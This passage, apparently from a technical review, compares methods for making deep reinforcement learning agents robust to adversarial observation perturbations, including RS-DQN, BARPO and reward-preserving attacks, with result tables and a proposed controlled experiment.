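Under attack, the fine-tuned agents reached their own goal an average of 5.7 times per 1,000 steps, up from 1.0 before fine-tuning. They reached the adversary's goal 6.0 times, down from 10.8. But without an attack, they reached their own goal 9.4 times, down 18% from 11.5. Results under attack varied greatly (the 5.7 average had a standard deviation of 4.6), and some agents did not become robust.

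The comparison supports waiting, but the fine-tuned agents had already trained for 5 million steps, and Lee and colleagues don't show that the total training was equal. The untrained agents also faced an already trained adversary at full strength from the start. A gradually increasing attack might have worked, and Lee and colleagues suggest trying one. They think strong attacks may leave some agents without a useful learning signal.

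Attacks on actions also differ from attacks on observations. A driver whose steering is disturbed can see where the car has gone and correct it at the next step, but false observations can both cause a mistake and hide it. Behzadan and Hsu's earlier CartPole results suggest that even a converged agent can fail under attacks on its observations, since their agent did not recover while they attacked 80% or more of them.

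### Comparing the orders fairly

The closest comparison of early and late starts with the same adversarial loss is on ProcGen, a collection of video games whose levels are generated by a program. Oikarinen and colleagues trained RADIAL-PPO with 2.5 million steps of standard training followed by 22.5 million steps of robust training. They also tried fine-tuning a fully trained standard agent and found similar results. They preferred the early start because it took less computation in total, but did not publish the returns for the late start.

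After the same 25 million steps, the early-start agents' natural returns on the training levels were 7% lower than standard PPO's in FruitBot, 14% lower in CoinRun and 24% lower in Jumper. If fine-tuning did lead to similar returns, delaying adversarial training did not remove this loss. On new levels, the early-start agents did almost exactly as well as the standard agents in FruitBot and CoinRun, and 9% worse in Jumper, so part of the loss may reflect less memorisation of the training levels.

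Unequal training can easily distort such comparisons. In *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, RADIAL-PPO has a natural return of 2,143 in Walker2d after 2 million steps, and 5,251 in the comparison that allows more training. An experimenter who gave only one order the extra steps could mistake their effect for a benefit of timing. (The higher number matches the return that Oikarinen and colleagues published for 4 million steps, so the two agents may also differ in their code.)

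None of these experiments gives both orders the same total number of steps while keeping the loss and attack schedule under control. A suitable test could train SA-DQN for 6 million steps in four ways:

| Group | Standard phase | $\varepsilon$ grows over | Full $\varepsilon$ for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6M | – | – |
| Early | none | 1M | 5M |
| Gradual | none | 5M | 1M |
| Late | 4M | 1M | 1M |

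The gradual and late groups would spend the same time at full $\varepsilon$, so that time would not explain a difference between them. $\varepsilon$ would increase at the same rate in the early and late groups, but the early group would spend much longer in robust training. Continuing all four groups beyond 6 million steps would show whether the late group was still catching up in robustness, and whether its natural return had fallen behind that of continued standard training.

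Each group would need its own search for the best adversarial weight, using the same number of trials as the other groups, followed by at least ten new training runs with the chosen weight. The experimenter should record natural return, robust return and computing time throughout. Repeating the test on a game small enough for the true action values to be calculated would show how many greedy actions are wrong when the loss begins, and how long each mistake lasts.

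If lock-in is the larger problem, mistakes should last longest in the early group, and replacing SA-DQN's hinge with RADIAL's loss should narrow the difference. If dependence on fragile features is the larger problem, the late group should learn the task as fast as the standard group but need longer at full $\varepsilon$ than the early group to become equally robust.

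## Keeping both objectives but changing the adversary or the network

Besides delaying the adversarial loss, an experimenter can keep it from interfering with learning by applying it to a separate network that only chooses actions, or by training against an adversary that does less damage to the return. Training can then use both the robust and ordinary objectives from start to finish.

### One network for values and another for actions

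*Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fischer, Stalder and colleagues, 2019) introduces Robust Student-DQN (RS-DQN), which splits a DQN agent into two networks with the same architecture. A Q-network estimates action values, and a "student" network chooses the actions.

The student plays the game, and the algorithm stores its experience. Each training step then makes two updates. One is an ordinary temporal-difference update of the Q-network, with no adversarial loss. For the other, a gradient search looks for an observation $\hat s$ in the perturbation ball that makes the student less likely to take its preferred action. The student then learns to choose, at that false observation, the action $a_Q$ that the Q-network ranks first at the true one:

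$$\mathcal{L}_S = -\ln \pi_S(a_Q\,|\,\hat s), \qquad a_Q = \arg\max_a Q(s,a)$$

Suppose the Q-network ranks A first, but at the false observation the student gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The loss is 1.20, and its gradient pushes the student's output for A up with a strength of 0.7, B's down with 0.6 and C's down with 0.1. This update doesn't change the Q-network's values. If new rewards later lead the Q-network to rank B first, the student's next update raises B instead. SA-DQN's hinge would have pushed against that change in the Q-network's values.

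The robust loss can still affect the values indirectly, because the student collects the experience. Fischer and colleagues argue that the Q-network will approach the correct values whatever the student learns, provided exploration is random enough. In their experiments, the agent stopped taking uniformly random actions after 200,000 of 4 million frames and then explored only through random noise in the student's weights. They multiplied the variance of this noise by four because the student lags behind the Q-network and may need more varied experience. If the student can't learn to make some choice robustly, the Q-network will get little evidence about that choice.

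They trained agents on five Atari games and tested each one in 15 episodes. The attack changes each pixel by about 1/255.

| Game | Natural return, DQN | Natural return, RS-DQN | Return under attack, DQN | Return under attack, RS-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.0 | 29.3 | 0.0 | 27.9 |
| BankHeist | 222 | 113 | 3 | 121 |
| Pong | 20.2 | 16.7 | −20.7 | 15.9 |
| Boxing | 95.9 | 93.3 | −2.8 | 70.3 |
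| RoadRunner | 9,407 | 11,920 | 0 | 9,293 |

RS-DQN was far more robust in every game, but its natural return was lower in four of the five. The paper describes a gradual increase in $\varepsilon$ only for another version of the method, so these student networks were apparently trained with full-sized perturbations from the start and still learned to play.

The size of the loss in natural return is uncertain. In BankHeist, the standard deviation between episodes was larger than the mean for both agents. RS-DQN's natural return in that game was 113 in one run and 239 in another, in which an attacker also interfered with training. The higher figure matches the low score that Zhang and colleagues quote for RS-DQN. But Fischer and colleagues' standard DQN scored only 222, compared with 1,308 for Zhang and colleagues' DQN, so most of the shortfall comes from a weaker base agent rather than from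 the robust training.

The other version of RS-DQN uses interval bounds to guarantee that no observation in the ball changes the student's action. Between frame 500,000 and frame 4 million, it enlarges the ball and shifts weight from the ordinary imitation loss to the robust one. On average, the guarantee covered changes of 1.1 to 2.0 brightness levels per pixel, while standard DQN had almost no guaranteed range. Natural return fell from 33.0 with standard DQN to 32.5 with the robust agents in Freeway, but the drop was much larger in Pong (20.2 to 5.1) and RoadRunner (9,407 to 5,167). This comparison favours DQN because Fischer and colleagues used the best-scoring snapshot of each DQN agent but the final weights of each robust one.

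Separating the networks requires storing a second network and making two updates per step, as well as running the search or computing the bounds. Without attacks or defences, both kinds of agent played at up to about 266 frames per second, so the second network alone added little time.

Fischer and colleagues did not test the same adversarial loss on a single network, so their results don't show how much the separation helps. They relied on earlier reports that adversarial training makes a Q-network play much worse. SA-DQN later reached high returns in several of the same games with one network, although its adversarial loss started only after 1.5 million steps.

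The separation should protect the values of suboptimal actions, at least in the Q-network. The student's own ranking of actions is probably no more reliable than the rankings Korkmaz tested, because its loss only trains it to pick the best action. Nobody appears to have run the forced-action test on either network.

### An adversary that ignores the return

BARPO keeps one policy network but replaces the return-minimising adversary of max-min training. Its adversary searches for the observations that change the policy most, as measured by the KL divergence:

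$$\max_\theta\; V^{\pi_\theta \circ \nu^\diamond}(\mu_0) \quad\text{where}\quad \nu^\diamond(s) = \arg\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\,|\,s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\,|\,\hat s)\big)$$

This is a bilevel (two-level) problem. The inner level chooses the false observations without considering reward, and the outer level trains the policy to earn a high return despite them. SA-PPO uses the same kind of search, but penalises the change in the policy instead of measuring how much reward the changed policy would earn.

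In practice, the agent collects experience without an attack. For each recorded state, the algorithm takes ten noisy gradient steps to search for the observation with the largest KL divergence. It then computes the usual PPO objective as if the agent had chosen its recorded action from that observation. The max-min version works the same way but searches for the observation that most reduces the PPO objective for the recorded action. Either version can add the ordinary PPO loss at the true observation, which Li and colleagues call guidance.

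Suppose a policy gives actions A, B and C probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the agent took A, with an advantage of +2. One false observation changes the probabilities to 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30, and another changes them to 0.45, 0.05 and 0.50. The max-min adversary picks the first because it reduces the PPO term more, from 2 to 1.2. BARPO's adversary picks the second because it changes the policy more, with a KL divergence of 0.41 instead of 0.09. The PPO term then falls only to 1.8, because A, the action the agent needs to learn, keeps most of its probability.

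Li and colleagues support the choice of KL divergence with a theorem. If an adversary lowers a policy's value by gradient descent, the value falls by an amount at least proportional to the KL divergence the adversary causes, as long as that divergence is small. Because the theorem only covers adversaries that are already trying to lower the value, it doesn't guarantee that an adversary that only maximises the divergence will do harm.

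In the earlier example, where an agent can work or rest in a poor state and a good state, max-min training can trap the agent in always resting. BARPO's adversary shows the agent the other state whenever its policy differs between the two. If the resting agent learns to work in the poor state, this adversary makes it work in the good state instead. Its value under attack rises from −0.65 to 0.22, then to 1.03 once it learns to work in both states. The max-min adversary would leave the observations alone when the agent has learned to work only in the poor state, because that policy already has the lowest possible value, −2.09.

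The agent escapes because it can predict the adversary and compensate. Such compensation would be harmful at the two forks where the correct turns differ. An agent facing BARPO's adversary could learn to take the wrong turn at each fork, since the swapped observations would then make it go the right way. It would earn the full reward under that attack but no reward without it. The consistency assumption rules out this problem only where it holds exactly. Adding the ordinary PPO loss directly trains the agent to perform well on true observations too.

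### Separating the adversary from the guidance

Li and colleagues trained agents with each adversary, with and without guidance. Each cell gives the natural return followed by the return under the worst of six attacks. (The values 1,086 and 5,390 are calculated from percentages in the paper.)

| Robot | Max-min | BARPO without guidance | Max-min with guidance | BARPO with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
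| Hopper | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,675 / 1,037 | 3,699 / 1,130 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,287 / 3,473 | 4,206 / 2,496 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,412 / 1,079 | 3,619 / 3,337 | 4,997 / 1,086 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 1,709 / 1,648 | 3,647 / 2,659 | 5,390 / 1,185 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Without guidance, switching to the softer adversary raised both the natural and the worst-case return in all four environments. The natural return rose by about 75% in Hopper, 104% in Walker2d, 156% in HalfCheetah and 113% in Ant, and the worst-case return rose by 4%, 173%, 209% and 61%, respectively. However, the return under one learned attack in Hopper fell by 41%, from 1,799 to 1,060.

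In Humanoid, where max-min training had failed, BARPO without guidance reached a natural return of 6,177, higher than standard PPO's, and a return of 5,871 under the most damaging of four attacks.

Guidance helped the natural return of max-min agents more than their robustness, and their worst-case returns stayed below 1,200 in HalfCheetah and Ant. With BARPO's adversary, guidance raised both natural and worst-case returns in Hopper and Ant. In Walker2d, it raised the natural return by 10% but lowered the worst-case return by 22%. In HalfCheetah, it lowered the worst-case return by 5%.

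Softening the adversary didn't bring natural return up to standard PPO's level in every environment. Without guidance, BARPO's was still 28% lower in HalfCheetah and 32% lower in Ant. It recovered most of that difference only with the ordinary loss.

The goal of the adversary's search seems to matter more than its thoroughness. Doubling BARPO's search from ten steps to twenty changed the natural return by less than 4% on each of the four smaller robots. One possible reason is that the max-min search relies on noisy advantage estimates. If an estimate has the wrong sign, the adversary trains the agent to resist the wrong mistake. BARPO's search doesn't use these estimates, although its policy update does.

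Li and colleagues also tested whether the KL divergence alone explains the improvement. Their comparison method has the same returns as SA-PPO, which penalises the divergence directly. The comparison method's natural returns were within 7% of BARPO's on all four robots. BARPO's worst-case returns were 4% higher in Hopper, 171% in Walker2d, 120% in HalfCheetah and 20% in Ant. Both ways of using this adversary kept the natural return high, and training for return under attack added robustness, especially in Walker2d and HalfCheetah.

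### Where BARPO does not lead

Li and colleagues compared BARPO with guidance against PPO, SA-PPO, RADIAL and WocaR on the four smaller robots. BARPO had the highest worst-case return on all four, beating the next best method by 4% in Hopper, 154% in Walker2d, 40% in HalfCheetah and 20% in Ant.

BARPO had the highest natural return only in Hopper. SA-PPO scored 3% more than BARPO in Walker2d, and standard PPO scored 4% more in HalfCheetah and 7% more in Ant. In a separate test on Humanoid, BARPO scored 6,615 without an attack and SA-PPO scored 6,315.

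BARPO's advantage over SA-PPO in Ant depends on a single attack, PA-AD, which trains an adversary to choose a harmful change in the agent's action. Under PA-AD, BARPO scored 2,825 and SA-PPO scored 2,355. SA-PPO had a higher natural return and did better under the other five attacks, including a learned attack where it scored 4,227 against BARPO's 3,367. BARPO's worst-case return in Walker2d and HalfCheetah also comes from PA-AD, so a better-tuned attacker of this kind could change the ranking.

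In Walker2d, raising the weight on BARPO's adversarial loss from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the natural return from 4,732 to 4,401 but raised the worst-case return from about 2,700 to 3,254. HalfCheetah showed the same tradeoff. The published comparison uses a weight of 0.3 for Walker2d and 1.0 for Ant.

### Attacks that leave the task solvable

An attack of fixed strength can be harmless in one state and make the task impossible in another. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge. An agent on open ground can lose nearly all the information in its observations and still recover, but the same attack on the bridge makes crossing virtually impossible, however long the agent trains. If there is no other route, the agent never gets the reward it needs to learn from.

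Their method limits the attack separately for each state and action. An attack is permitted if an agent adapted to it could still obtain the value

$$Q_{\text{attack}} \;\ge\; Q_{\text{worst}} + \alpha\,\big(Q_{\text{none}} - Q_{\text{worst}}\big)$$

Here $Q_{\text{none}}$ is the best value without an attack, and $Q_{\text{worst}}$ is the best value under the strongest attack in the original set. The parameter $\alpha$ is the share of the difference between them that must remain achievable. If the two values are 10 and 2, then $\alpha = 0.6$ permits only attacks under which an agent could still earn at least 6.8. Setting $\alpha = 0$ allows every attack in the set, and setting $\alpha = 1$ allows only attacks that do not reduce the achievable value.

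The parameter also affects how cautious the agent becomes. Suppose a risky route is worth 10 without an attack and 2 under the strongest one, while a safe route is worth 8 and 6. If the adversary always attacks up to the limit, then at $\alpha = 0.6$ the risky route is worth 6.8 and the safe one 7.2. At $\alpha = 0.7$, the values are 7.6 and 7.4. The agent should therefore switch to the risky route once $\alpha$ exceeds $2/3$.

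Schott and colleagues also proved that the limited attacks preserve the order of all action values if the strongest attack would reduce every value to the same minimum. With a minimum of 0 and $\alpha = 0.6$, values of 10, 8 and 3 become 6, 4.8 and 1.8. Such an adversary gives the agent no reason to misorder its suboptimal actions. However, the proof applies to ideal values, and a neural network's estimates may still be wrong.

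A deep reinforcement learning agent doesn't have access to these values, so the method trains additional networks to estimate the returns of a slightly older copy of the agent at different attack strengths. At each step, it compares 40 strengths and finds the largest one that satisfies the rule. It then draws the attack strength at random. The draws fall below this limit 99% of the time and average about 22% of it, so most attacks are well below the limit. A standard gradient attack sets the direction of the perturbation.

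If the estimates become outdated, the attacks can shrink to nothing or jump to full strength. The agent may then lose its robustness, or even its ability to do the task. Schott and colleagues therefore keep training the extra networks throughout.

They tested the method on HalfCheetah. The agent first trained for 20 million steps without an adversary, using soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns from stored experience. It then trained for another 30 million steps under attack. Values of $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well across a wide range of attack strengths, and 0.6 worked best.

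Agents trained at one constant attack strength did well under attacks of about that strength, but not under much weaker or stronger ones. Drawing the strength uniformly at random gave broader robustness. In the main comparison, the agent trained with $\alpha = 0.6$ had a higher return than these agents, both without an attack and at every attack strength tested. With other kinds of attack, some constant-strength agents did slightly better than it at particular strengths, but worse without an attack or under stronger attacks.

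These results come from one robot and three training runs per setting. They also don't show that adapting attack strength to the state caused the improvement, because the method's attacks were mostly weak, whereas uniform sampling chooses strong ones much more often. A useful control would use the same mixture of strengths but assign them to states at random.

### An adversary that must justify its force

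In *Taming the Adversary*, Lee and Lee (2026) regulate an adversary that applies forces to a physical system instead of falsifying observations. The adversary maximises the controller's accumulated cost divided by the accumulated squared force. Doubling the force therefore increases this ratio only if the cost more than quadruples. For a given adversary, the controller's update keeps its usual direction, so any benefit comes from the forces it faces during training.

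On a simulated double pendulum, this method had the lowest average cost with no force applied and at every force tested. Under a constant force of 4, its controllers fell in 8% of episodes, compared with at least 54% for the main baselines, which included training against an adversary that only maximised the cost. Training with random forces also helped, but less. On an easier single pendulum, the method had no clear advantage. Lee and Lee think regulating the adversary helps most where an unrestricted one would make training most unstable. These results may not apply directly to adversaries that falsify observations, since a controller can still see the effects of a push.

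### Is the problem strength or timing?

The comparison between max-min training and BARPO without guidance is the best evidence that the adversary matters independently of timing. On the four smaller robots, both methods used the same gradual increase in $\varepsilon$ and neither began with standard training, so a later start can't explain the large increase in natural return. Joint training can therefore work much better against a softer adversary, and at least part of the conflict comes from how the adversary chooses its attacks.

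At the other extreme, Schott and colleagues began the attacks only after every agent had finished standard training. The strength of the attacks still affected both the natural return and the return under attack, so the choice of adversary matters even when the agent is already competent.

Neither experiment shows how much timing matters once the adversary is soft. Li and colleagues increased $\varepsilon$ gradually for all their agents, so BARPO might do worse with a full-sized ball from the first update. Measuring the effect of timing would require training against each adversary from both an untrained policy and a competent one, with the same total number of steps. If max-min training did as well as BARPO from the competent policy, starting adversarial training later could substitute for softening the adversary.

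The evidence about softer adversaries also comes from policy-gradient and actor-critic methods, while the lock-in argument is about Q-networks trained to keep their current greedy action. BARPO's success supports the claim that a strong adversary can trap a policy, but it doesn't test whether SA-DQN's hinge delays the correction of a wrong action ranking. RADIAL's weighting does soften the push to keep the greedy action in Q-networks, but RADIAL also differs from SA-DQN in its bounds and training schedule, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the weighting.
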